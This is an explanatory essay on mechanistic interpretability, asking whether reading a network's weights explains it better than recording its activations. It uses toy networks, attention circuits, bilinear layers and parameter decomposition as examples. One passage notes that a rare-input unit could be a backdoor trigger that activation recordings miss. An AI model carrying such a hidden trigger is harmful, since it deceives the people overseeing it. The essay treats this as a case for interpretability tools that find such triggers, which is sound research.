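# Can static weight analysis explain a neural network better than activation analysis?

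## Weights, activations and what counts as an explanation

A neural network is a program made mostly of numbers called weights. Engineers choose its general layout, or architecture, and a training procedure adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the network does well on its training examples. Nobody writes down the rules that a trained network follows, and for most networks nobody knows them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those rules by studying the inside of a network. Researchers can study the weights, which stay fixed after training, or the activations, which are the values the network computes with those weights for each input. They disagree about which to start with and how much either can explain without the other.

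The fixed numbers are the weights, or parameters. The computed values are the activations, and a single run from input to output is a forward pass. The textbook section *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks* writes a whole network as f(x) = fₙ(fₙ₋₁(… f₂(f₁(x)))). Each function in that chain is a layer, which takes a list of numbers and returns another. Each entry in the returned list is a unit. The layers before the last one are hidden layers. In the simplest design, a unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products plus a constant called the bias, which training also sets, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

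### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with three inputs, each either 0 or 1, three hidden units and one output:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)
h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 10·x3 - 11.5)
y  = h1 - 2·h2 + 10·h3
```

The weights are the numbers in those four lines. The activations are the values of h1, h2 and h3 in the table, where each row is one forward pass.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
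|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |

If x3 is 0, the network computes exclusive-or, so the output is 1 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1. This half of the example comes from section 6.1 of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. In a recap of the chapter in *Goodfellow Deep Learning*, Ma (2025) explains that a purely linear model cannot compute exclusive-or because no single straight line separates the inputs that should give 1 from those that should give 0. The unit h3 is an addition to the textbook example. It outputs 0 on seven of the eight inputs. On (1,1,1), its sum is 12 − 11.5 = 0.5, which the output multiplies by 10, so y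 jumps from 0 to 5.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and researchers usually look for it as a direction in the space of activations, not as a single unit. (This is a working convention, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field has no agreed definition.) In this network, exclusive-or is such a feature. No hidden unit equals it, because h1 counts how many of x1 and x2 are on, and h2 is 1 only when both are. The combination h1 − 2·h2 equals it, and this is the direction (1, −2, 0) in the three-dimensional space of hidden activations. Someone who looked only at the hidden activations would have no particular reason to pick that direction over any other, because the reason is in the output weights.

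In superposition, a layer represents more features or performs more computations than it has dimensions. A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. A feature that is fully on then also registers as −0.5 along each of the other two. These errors do little harm when features rarely occur together, so a network can represent many more features than it has units. This makes the network harder to interpret, because one unit's value mixes several features and the weights attached to it serve several purposes at once.

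Ablation means removing or zeroing a part of a network to see what changes. Setting h2 to 0 changes the output on (1,1,0) from 0 to 2. Setting h3 to 0 changes the output only on (1,1,1), where it drops from 5 to 0. A researcher who ablated h3 only on inputs where x3 is 0 would conclude that h3 does nothing, which is true for those inputs but not for (1,1,1).

### What each kind of evidence leaves out

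Suppose a researcher records every activation on a million inputs, and x3 is 0 in all of them. The column for h3 is all zeros, so no statistic computed from it can recover the 5. Including some inputs with x3 = 1 may not be enough. If x3 is on once in a thousand inputs, and x1 and x2 are each on half the time, independently, then (1,1,1) occurs once in 4,000 inputs on average. There is about a 78% chance that a recording of 1,000 inputs doesn't include it.

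A researcher can find the case by reading the weights, without waiting for it to turn up in the data. The unit h3 is above 0 only if x1 + x2 + 10·x3 exceeds 11.5, so if each input is 0 or 1, all three must be 1. Atkinson (2024) argues in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that the weights and architecture together determine what a network does on every possible input, while methods that learn from activations depend on the data someone chose and can miss behaviour that only a rare combination of conditions brings out. Atkinson also thinks it would be foolish to throw away the enormous amount of information in activations. The calculation for h3 relies on knowing that the inputs are 0 or 1, which the weights don't show. If x1 and x2 could each be 6, h3 would be above 0 even with x3 at 0.

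Nobody can tell from the four lines of arithmetic what x3 stands for. It might be a fire alarm, in which case the jump to 5 is presumably the most important thing the network does. It might be an unconnected wire. It might be the trigger of a backdoor, a behaviour that someone built in to appear only when the input contains a particular signal. The weights are identical in all three cases. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares the problem to reverse-engineering a compiled program. Every number is visible, and the hard part is working out what the numbers represent, much as a programmer has to invent names for the values in a processor's registers. The paper adds that neuroscientists, who map which neurons connect to which, would greatly value weights as complete as these.

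Recent experiments in which language models read weights suggest how much this matters in networks that nobody can work through by hand. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of small networks as text and asked what each was trained to do. Without tools, Astra read 17,253 weights and correctly answered, with 99% confidence, that the network played the video game Breakout. But Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, point out that the prompt included labels. Each input had a known position on a ten-by-ten board and a stated role, such as agent or obstacle, which is like being told what x3 is. They trained networks on three games of their own with the same labels. Astra recovered where things were on the board in every run but mostly missed how the game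 worked, such as which action whacks a mole.

Without labels, the readers still identified structure fairly well but did worse at naming. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 only the middle layers of three small language models, trained on Python code, English, and Japanese in Latin letters. The layers that tie numbers to characters were removed. In all 15 runs, Claude found the component that copies earlier text, but it also identified the training data as English every time. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) took an image classifier with ten outputs, four for vehicles and six for animals, and moved the vehicles to different output positions. Claude still found the two groups at their new positions, but it named the classes by the dataset's usual order, and all nine of its interpretations of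 class pairs were wrong.

These results don't show that weights lack meaning. Ahmed's result came from a single run by a reader without even a calculator, and a more thorough reader might have traced a wheel-shaped pattern from the pixels to the right output. In the study by Takehi and colleagues, Astra correctly named the language in all six attempts on similar middle layers, so those layers must still have contained some clue to it.

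A trained network's weights also carry traces of its training inputs. Standard training adjusts the weight on x3 in response to an example only when x3 is not 0. If x3 had been 0 throughout training, its weight would have stayed near its small random starting value or shrunk, so a weight of 10 is evidence that x3 was on at some point. Goworek and colleagues saw this effect in a mole-whacking network that had used only six of its nine holes in a short training run. Astra found exactly those six. The weight still doesn't show whether x3 will ever be on after training, because that depends on the world the network runs in.

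### Static, data-informed and activation analysis

Static weight analysis draws conclusions from the weights and architecture without running the network on data. Solving the inequality for h3 is a small example. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) presents a method for a full-sized model, CLIP, which links images with text. The method splits the weights into directions using singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, and matches those directions to concepts. The paper contrasts this data-free method with activation-based methods that need large image collections.

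Activation analysis studies the activations a network produces on a chosen set of inputs. Its usual tools are probes and sparse autoencoders. Probes are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from activations. Sparse autoencoders are models trained to reconstruct activations using only a few features from a large dictionary. Everything these tools find depends on the input distribution, which is the range of inputs and how often each occurs.

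Data-informed weight analysis lies between the two. It explains a network in terms of its weights but uses activations on real inputs to decide which weights matter. Much of the work called "weight-based" is of this kind, and WeightLens is a clear example. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes it as interpreting features directly from weights, without a dataset. WeightLens starts from transcoders, which are models trained to imitate a network layer using a large set of features, few of which are active at once. A transcoder splits the influence of one feature on another into two factors: how active the first feature is on a given input, and a fixed number that depends only on the weights. In the three-input network, h3's contribution to the output likewise splits into the value of h3 (0 or 0.5) and the weight 10. WeightLens keeps the fixed numbers that stand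 out statistically and uses them to derive a list of words, or pieces of words, that should activate the feature. It then runs the network and discards every candidate that doesn't activate the feature.

The last step checks the candidates against activations because Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that strong connections in the weights do not always hold in context, and that weights alone can mislead for features that depend on context. The method also uses activations to train the transcoders. This is a sensible design, but because it relies on activations, evidence that it works does not show that static analysis works on its own.

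The same goes for parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simple pieces. The procedure in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) learns which pieces the network needs on each example by testing which ones it can ablate without changing the output. The pieces are made of weights, but how the weights are split depends on the examples. If x3 = 0 in every example, such a procedure could always ablate h3 without changing the output, so it would have no basis for identifying h3 as a mechanism. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) goes further by learning the pieces jointly with the activation features they read and write.

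Even the experiments in which a language model "natively" reads weights do not all rely on raw weights alone. Goworek and colleagues cite a critic's count that only three of the original experiments did. In every experiment on a language model, Astra had a Python environment, and in one it could also run forward passes. Whether a success counts for static analysis depends on these details, which titles and abstracts tend to leave out.

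### Three tests of an explanation

Comparing the three kinds of analysis also requires a standard for what an explanation should achieve. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things people might want from an explanation, each of which can be turned into a test: prediction, the ability to manipulate the network, and a sense of understanding.

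An explanation should predict what the network does on new inputs. Sharkey and colleagues require this for arbitrary inputs, which is much harder than predicting behavior on new inputs that resemble the old ones. The explanation "it computes exclusive-or" predicts the output correctly whenever x3 = 0 but fails on (1,1,1). Static analysis can do very well on this test when the network is orderly enough. Goworek and colleagues asked two models to translate a Breakout network into ordinary Python code from its weights, given the game's rules but without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. However, Astra had written that network itself as a hand-designed strategy, with only 815 of its 20,486 weights nonzero, whereas training makes nearly all of a network's weights nonzero.

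Prediction alone is a weak standard, though, because a perfect copy of a network would predict all of its outputs without explaining them. *Weight Oracles* (2026) cites work from 2020 that predicted how well trained networks perform from summary statistics of their weights, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be perfect). Those predictions don't explain how any of the networks does its task.

So an explanation should also predict the effect of an intervention, such as an ablation. For example, two accounts of the exclusive-or half predict all four outputs correctly but disagree about what happens when h2 is ablated. In the logical account, h1 registers "at least one input is on", h2 registers "both are on", and the output is 1 when the first is true and the second is false. In the arithmetical account, h1 counts the inputs that are on, and the output is that count, minus 2 when the count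 reaches 2. If h2 is set to 0 on the input (1,1,0), the logical account predicts an output of 1 and the arithmetical account predicts 2. The network outputs 2.

Intervention tests do not always narrow the candidates to one explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute exclusive-or, then enumerated the explanations that perfectly met the field's own criteria. One search strategy produced 159 explanations and another 45,543, most of them incompatible with one another. For one of the strategies, the criteria included agreement under interventions. Since even a network this small allows so many explanations, a claim to have found *the* mechanism in a large one needs more support than a perfect score on these criteria.

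The third test is whether a person can understand the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) ties this to compression. A good explanation answers a "why" question by exploiting regularities, so that the listener has less to keep track of than before. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) offers a measurable version, which is the share of a model's responses that people predict correctly with the explanation minus the share they predict correctly without it. How far networks can be explained this way is an open question. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) conjectures that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn, and calls this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) gives partial evidence from a language model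 built to have few active connections, in which 12 to 31% of the weights have a single short description of what they are for. This is encouraging for individual weights, but most of them still lack such a description, even though the network was designed to be easy to interpret.

Whether static weight analysis explains a network better than activation analysis may well depend on the test. In the three-input network, the weights are better for prediction, because they can be used to calculate the output of 5 on (1,1,1), which recordings with x3 = 0 can't provide. They are also better for intervention, because they show what removing h3 would do on that input. It is less clear whether they are better for understanding. "The output is 5 when all three inputs are on" is exact, but it doesn't help the person responsible for the network much until someone finds out what x3 is.

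## The case for reading the weights

The case for reading the weights rests on the undisputed premise that weights cover every possible input, while recorded activations cover only the inputs researchers choose. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, base three practical objections to activation analysis on this premise. First, a component can behave differently on different inputs, so researchers who watch it on one task may miss its other functions. Second, finding all its functions could mean running the network on its whole training corpus, which takes a lot of compute and is impossible if the corpus isn't available. Third, the inputs that activate a component can give a misleading idea of what it does.

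Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, add that sparse autoencoders describe which features are present, but not how the network forms them or what effect they have later. Some researchers who favour weights go further and argue that a method which breaks up one layer's activations in isolation will tend to find features of the activations, the patterns that make the recorded numbers easiest to summarise. The goal is to find features of the model, the ones that its later layers use. There are four arguments for thinking that these two kinds of feature differ.

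### Features of the activations, features of the model

The first is that data contain structure that a network never uses. Suppose a network computes a function of two numbers, x and y, and every pair (x, y) in the data falls on one complicated curve. The network treats the two numbers as unrelated, but its activations still trace a version of the curve because it computes them from x and y. A researcher who finds the curve may well think the network represents it. Real data are full of regularities like this, and a network of limited size can use only some of them. A full description of the activations could therefore be harder to produce than a full description of the network.

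Second, even when the network does use a pattern, the learned dictionary may divide it differently than the network does. For example, a sparse autoencoder with 500 features can cover a curve that winds through a ten-dimensional activation space with 500 short segments, only a few of them active at a time. The network's later layers might instead read the curve along 100 directions, which are coarser than the autoencoder's over most of the curve but much finer on some crucial stretch. The activations don't show which stretch is crucial. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, sparse autoencoders do find features that tile the curve encoding each word's position in the text.

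The third argument is that a sparse autoencoder can learn combinations of features instead of the separate features that the network uses. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. The natural dictionary has "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", with two features active for each object. But a sparse autoencoder is rewarded for having few features active at once, so it does better with "blue square", "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle", where only one is active for each object. Changing the size of this reward probably won't help. If the recording happened to contain no red circles, the autoencoder would have no feature for them, but someone who knew that later layers read colour and shape separately could work out what the network does with one.

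Fourth, a network often needs several units to approximate one function, and the extra units leave debris in the activations. The standard example is a layer of ten ReLU units that approximates x². Here is one way to set its weights by hand:

```
p0 = ReLU(x)        n0 = ReLU(-x)
p1 = ReLU(x - 1)    n1 = ReLU(-x - 1)
p2 = ReLU(x - 2)    n2 = ReLU(-x - 2)
p3 = ReLU(x - 3)    n3 = ReLU(-x - 3)
p4 = ReLU(x - 4)    n4 = ReLU(-x - 4)

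y = p0 + 2·(p1 + p2 + p3 + p4) + n0 + 2·(n1 + n2 + n3 + n4)
```

The output is exactly x² at every whole number from −5 to 5 and is off by at most 0.25 in between. At x = 3, p0, p1 and p2 are 3, 2 and 1, the other seven units are 0, and y = 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The next layer receives only this weighted sum, so changes to the ten activations that keep y the same have no effect on it. Lowering p0 by 2 and raising p1 by 1, for example, keeps y at 9. The ten-dimensional space of activations has nine independent directions that don't change y. The one direction perpendicular to all nine is given by the output weights, (1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2).

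Suppose a researcher has only the activations and runs principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. If x is spread evenly between −5 and 5, the top direction contrasts the p units with the n units and accounts for about 72% of the variance. Moving along this direction has no effect on the output y, because it raises each p unit by exactly as much as it lowers the matching n unit, and the two changes cancel.

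Anyone could solve this example by glancing at the output weights, but a realistic version is harder. A layer of 40,000 units might compute 80,000 functions like x², each using ten units, and write the results into a space of 10,000 dimensions. The groups of ten would then overlap, and a dictionary learned from the activations might pick out directions that look almost meaningful because they cluster near the right groups. The 80,000 results would overlap in the output weights too, so a glance would no longer be enough. The example shows that activations alone are not enough to pick out the directions that matter, but leaves open whether weights alone are.

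The four arguments also apply only to activation analysis that looks at one layer and ignores what the network does next. Transcoders use more information and avoid some of these problems, but they have others. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a test on a small logical network whose mechanism was known in advance. Transcoders that spanned several layers matched the network's behaviour but got its mechanism wrong, representing a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps.

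### Where to look and what to copy

Weights are a better starting point only if people can read them. The clearest early success in reading them was with attention, the part of a language model that moves information between words.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix, W_E, turns each token into a vector. Every layer adds its results to that vector, and at the end an unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the total into a score for each possible next token. In between, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that each head's four weight matrices combine into two circuits with separate jobs:

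```
where to look:   W_Eᵀ · W_Qᵀ · W_K · W_E
what to copy:    W_U · W_O · W_V · W_E
```

In a one-layer model, each product is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, computed from the weights alone. The first table shows how strongly any current token attends to any earlier one. The second shows how much the head changes the score of each possible next token when it attends to a given earlier token.

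Elhage and colleagues read three-token patterns off these tables and found that the model makes an odd kind of mistake. Suppose a head has learned that "keep … in" is often followed by "mind" and "keep … at" by "bay". The current word ("in" or "at") affects how strongly the head attends to "keep", but which next words the head then favors depends only on "keep". So if the head raises the score of both correct phrases, it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". These errors would look like random noise in the model's predictions, but the weights show why they have to happen. The same tables indicated that 10 of the model's 12 heads mostly copy, meaning that attending to a token makes that token more likely to come next.

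This worked on very small models, which consisted of only one or two attention layers. Even there, a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives a table of some 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a large database, which is too big for anyone to hold in their head even though how it works is no mystery. In the second layer, which tokens a head attends to also depends on the output of the first layer's heads, so a simple table of token pairs can no longer fully describe it.

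Elhelo and Geva applied the "what to copy" table to full-sized models, up to Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters. They wrote down 20 relations as lists of token pairs, such as France and Paris for "country to capital". A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs for which the second token ranks near the top of the first token's row. They calculated the scores without running the model, then ran it to check them. On Llama-3.1 8B, scores for "country to capital" had a correlation of 0.85 with what the heads did in practice. In Pythia 12B, another open model, switching off the heads with the highest scores for that relation cut accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0 but hardly changed accuracy on other tasks. Switching off random heads left accuracy on capitals at 95%.

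By studying activity on particular tasks, researchers had already found attention heads that copy names or supply capital cities in two GPT-2 models. Analyzing the weights revealed those heads and 71 more that do similar things, 25 in one model and 46 in the other. Some of the additional heads may never matter on the earlier tasks, in which case studying activity on those tasks would miss them.

Still, the method covers what each head copies but not where it attends, and it can detect only operations that can be expressed as pairs of tokens. For the relation between a word and its last letter, the correlation also dropped from 0.67 to 0.36 once the head could attend to the rest of the prompt. A head may also be the wrong unit to study. Braun and colleagues split a language model's attention weights into simple pieces and found no query or key piece confined to one head, which they treat as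 weak evidence that computations are spread over several heads. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) divides heads into channels given by the singular vectors of their weight matrices. A channel carries information only when the two tokens involved activate the corresponding vectors, so the weights alone show which channels exist but not which ones a given input uses.

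### The trouble with nonlinearities

Being able to read attention layers isn't enough to read a whole language model, because language models also contain a second main type of layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Like the x² network, an MLP computes weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function to them, and then computes more weighted sums. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of their small models partly because they'd had much less success with them.

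The x² network shows why. Multiplying successive weight matrices together helps with attention, but it misleads here. Multiplying each unit's input weight by its output weight and adding the results gives 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9 for the p units and −9 for the n units. The total is 0, which suggests that x has no influence on the output. *Visualizing Weights* describes the same failure in an image classifier. Some of the classifier's units detect boundaries and respond to fine texture on either side of an edge. Certain units two layers earlier affect them strongly, in opposite directions depending on the image, but the two effects cancel when the weights are multiplied together. Ordinary networks contain many such nonlinear functions, and nobody has a general formula for tracing the effect of the weights through them.

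Pearce and colleagues get around this by changing the layer. A bilinear layer has no separate nonlinear function. Each unit takes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them, so unit a computes (wₐ·x)(vₐ·x). (A single such unit computes x² exactly, as x times x.) Now choose any direction u in the layer's output. The output along u is xᵀQx, where Q is a matrix made only of weights, so it holds for every input. Since Q can be made symmetric without changing any output, standard linear algebra splits it into eigenvectors eᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ:

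```
output along u = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + ...
```

Each term compares the input with one pattern, squares the match and multiplies it by a fixed number. The terms don't interact, so a researcher can keep the few with large eigenvalues and ignore the rest. For a layer that computes x₁ times x₂, which acts as a logical "and" when both are 0 or 1, the terms are ¼(x₁ + x₂)² and −¼(x₁ − x₂)², which cancel when only one input is 1.

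Pearce and colleagues found almost exactly this form in a small language model trained on children's stories. One output feature has two dominant eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. When a negation such as "not" coincides with a feature that favours negative words such as "bad", the output feature becomes active and favours positive words instead. The two leading terms alone correlated at 0.66 with the feature's true activity.

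In a network that reads handwritten digits, the leading patterns for a 5 (eigenvectors computed from the weights) pick out its top stroke and lower curve, and keeping only a handful of patterns per digit lowers accuracy by about 0.01%. Reading the weights also revealed that a network trained without any guard against overfitting relied on pixels at the outer edge of the image, which are active in fewer than 1% of the training images. Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors to build a faint mask covering only those pixels, without running the network. Adding the mask to images made the network misread digits. This is probably the best small demonstration of the premise, because the weakness involved inputs that would rarely appear when recording activations.

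The change barely hurts performance. Bilinear language models reached the same loss (prediction error) as models with a standard gated layer in the same training time, and did marginally worse on the same amount of data. The bigger limitation is that someone has to choose the output direction u. In a shallow network the natural choices are the final outputs, such as "this is a 5". Deep inside a language model, nobody knows which directions to choose. Pearce and colleagues took theirs from sparse autoencoders, which need data, so their language results depend on data as well as weights.

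WeightLens reads a transcoder instead of changing the network. Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested it on three language models, with about 250 features per layer, and had another language model grade the descriptions. WeightLens matched or beat methods based on strongly activating examples at describing features clearly enough for someone to write text that activates them. The activation-based descriptions did better on purity, meaning the features responded less often to text that didn't fit the description.

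But WeightLens could describe only some of the features:

| Model | Features with a validated description |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 58.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.4% |

The rest mostly depend on context. A list of tokens can describe a feature that responds to "apologize", but not one that responds to things the text has already mentioned. In the two newer models, coverage was worst in the middle layers. Where WeightLens found no description, the activation-based descriptions were also poor, so these features may be hard to describe with either method. If so, the gaps count less against WeightLens, but they still leave the middle layers poorly explained.

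### Networks with few weights

A more drastic answer is to train networks with very few nonzero weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small language models trained on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each remaining weight connects two units, and most units have only a few connections. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the advantage is that this rules out interference weights, which are accidental connections that appear when features share limited space.

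Gao and colleagues looked for the part of a network responsible for a task by pruning every unit the task didn't need, fixing each pruned unit at its average value. On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits that remained in their sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. One circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. An early unit detects that a token is a quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit to determine where to attend and the second to determine what to copy. The circuit has nine connections, and its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network.

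Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. This average gets weaker as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly. The model did fail in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. Their understanding of the mechanism thus passed the test of predicting behaviour on new inputs.

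However, the pruning used examples of each task, and the resulting circuits can misrepresent the model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the smaller circuits on most tasks and then tried a nonsense task, in which the model should say "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 units that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned any such rule. On a real task, pruning used only sentences that named a man and a woman. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, where the full model was right 81% of the time. Drori attributes the problem to the pruning method, not the sparse training. A method that is supposed to read weights can therefore have the same problem with chosen inputs.

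Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim study single weights without choosing a task. They set one nonzero weight from an MLP layer to zero and record where the model's predictions change in a large sample of ordinary text. They then give a language model the most affected places, and it writes up to 100 short Python rules for when the weight matters. A rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes at least 75% of the damage, restoring it everywhere else undoes at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text. For one weight in the model of Gao and colleagues, the rule was "the token is *import* or *from*". Restoring the weight there undid all of the damage, and restoring it elsewhere undid none.

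They scored each rule on the text it came from, on one fresh sample, and on ten more. In the strictest test, a weight counts only if its average score over those ten samples is reliably high.

| Model | Same text | Fresh text | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

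The range of 12 to 31% in the paper's abstract doesn't match any of these columns, so the table is the safer guide. The absolute numbers vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, but the four models ranked in the same order with every rule-writing model tested. The numbers are also roughly a lower bound, since a rule about nearby tokens can't express an idea like "this phrase refers to a person".

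Looking at single weights can also reveal more than looking at a unit's activations. In Drori's sparse model, one unit looks from its activations like a detector of speech verbs such as "said" and "whispered". Of its strongest input weights, six respond to speech verbs, three lower its activation on verbs like "thought" and "believed", and seven respond to punctuation. The unit's activation combines these contributions into a single sum, from which they can't be recovered separately.

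The test shows that single weights can have stable, describable roles across ordinary text when the network is sparse enough. But the rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. They also come from running the model on text, and the fresh samples resembled the old ones, so the test didn't cover the rare or strange inputs that made weights attractive to study.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They propose training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with maps that translate between the activations of the two. In an early trial, when they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely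 to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second trial worked less well. For existing dense networks, the bottom rows of the table suggest that the individual weight is the wrong unit to interpret, and parameter decomposition is an attempt to find better units.

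## Splitting the weights into parts that can be switched off

One way to find a better unit than the single weight is to ask which parts of the weights a network doesn't need for a given prediction. A language model that is closing a bracket presumably doesn't need whatever part of its weights stores the capital of France, so removing that part for this one prediction shouldn't change the output. Parameter decomposition uses this idea to train a split of the weights in which the network needs only a few pieces on any one input. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq and colleagues used a version called adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) to split all the attention and MLP weights of a small language model.

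### Pieces, masks and an adversary

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, which means a column of numbers U multiplied by a row of numbers Vᵀ. Such a matrix can do only one thing. It measures how far the incoming activations point in the direction V and adds that multiple of U to the outgoing ones, so V is what the piece reads and U is what it writes. VPD expresses every weight matrix W as a sum of these pieces, or subcomponents, plus a remainder Δ that holds whatever the pieces miss:

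```
W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + ... + U_C·V_Cᵀ + Δ
```

The number of pieces, C, can be larger than the number of rows or columns in W. This allows for superposition.

The three-input network that computes exclusive-or and jumps to 5 on (1,1,1) is small enough to split by hand. Its first layer of weights is the sum of two rank-one pieces:

```
1  1   0       1  1  0       0  0   0
1  1   0   =   1  1  0   +   0  0   0
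1  1  10       0  0  0       1  1  10
```

The left piece feeds h1 and h2, and the right piece feeds h3. The network needs the right piece only on (1,1,1), the only input where h3 is above 0.

Nobody can do this by hand for a language model, so VPD trains a second network to do it, at the same time as it learns the pieces. For every token and every piece, this network outputs a number g between 0 and 1, called the causal importance. A value of 1 means that the model needs the piece there. A value of 0 means that removing the piece, completely or partly, should leave the model's output unchanged. To check these scores, VPD multiplies each piece by a mask m and runs the model with the masked weights W′:

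```
m  = g + (1 − g)·r,   where r can be anything from 0 to 1
W′ = m₁·U₁V₁ᵀ + ... + m_C·U_C·V_Cᵀ + m_Δ·Δ
```

A piece with g = 1 therefore always stays at full strength, and a piece with g = 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1. The remainder always has g = 0, so the model has to manage without it too. The reconstruction loss measures how much the masks change the model's predictions:

```
L_recon = average over texts x of D( f(x | W), f(x | W′) )
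```

Here f(x | W) stands for the probabilities that the model with weights W gives to each possible next token. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

Partial masks can show that a piece matters even when removing it completely does not. On the input (1,1,0), removing the whole left-hand piece leaves the three-input network's output at 0, so the piece looks unnecessary. But with the piece at half strength, h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, so the output rises to 1. The correct answer came from h1 and h2 cancelling each other out, and complete removal hides this because it removes both at once.

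There are infinitely many permitted masks, so VPD tries only a sample. Some it draws at random. Others come from an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts r step by step to damage the predictions as much as it can. The full training objective has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changed predictions under the adversary's masks | Catches pieces that the model needs but the scores call unnecessary |
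| Stochastic reconstruction | Changed predictions under random masks | Keeps training from stalling early or caring only about worst cases |
| Importance minimality | High importance scores | Makes the model need as few pieces as possible on each token |
| Frequency minimality | Pieces that the model needs on many tokens | Breaks up pieces that do several unrelated jobs |
| Delta-L2 | A large remainder | Makes the pieces add up to the original weights |

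The frequency term is there because a rank-one piece isn't always simple. Suppose one piece serves two circuits that never run at the same time. Splitting it in two doesn't lower the number of pieces in use, since the model needs exactly one either way. The frequency term favors the split because it gives a larger penalty to one piece that the model needs half the time than to two pieces that it needs a quarter of the time each.

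### Why removal has to work in any combination

Bushnaq and colleagues use a counterexample to show why it isn't enough to remove all the unnecessary pieces at once and check that the output stays the same, though that test would be simpler.

A model's weights can be split into pieces that are only a lookup table of the training data. For each training text x, we invent a piece θₓ that alone gives the same output as the full model on x, and give it an importance of 1 on x and 0 on every other text. We then add a leftover piece, equal to the original weights minus all the invented pieces, with an importance of 0 everywhere. The pieces add up exactly to the model's weights, and each training text needs only one of them to reproduce the output perfectly. But making this split doesn't require looking inside the model, and the result is useless on a new text.

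Testing other combinations exposes the trick. On text x, the piece for another text y has an importance of 0, so VPD may leave it switched on. That adds weights unrelated to x and makes the output wrong.

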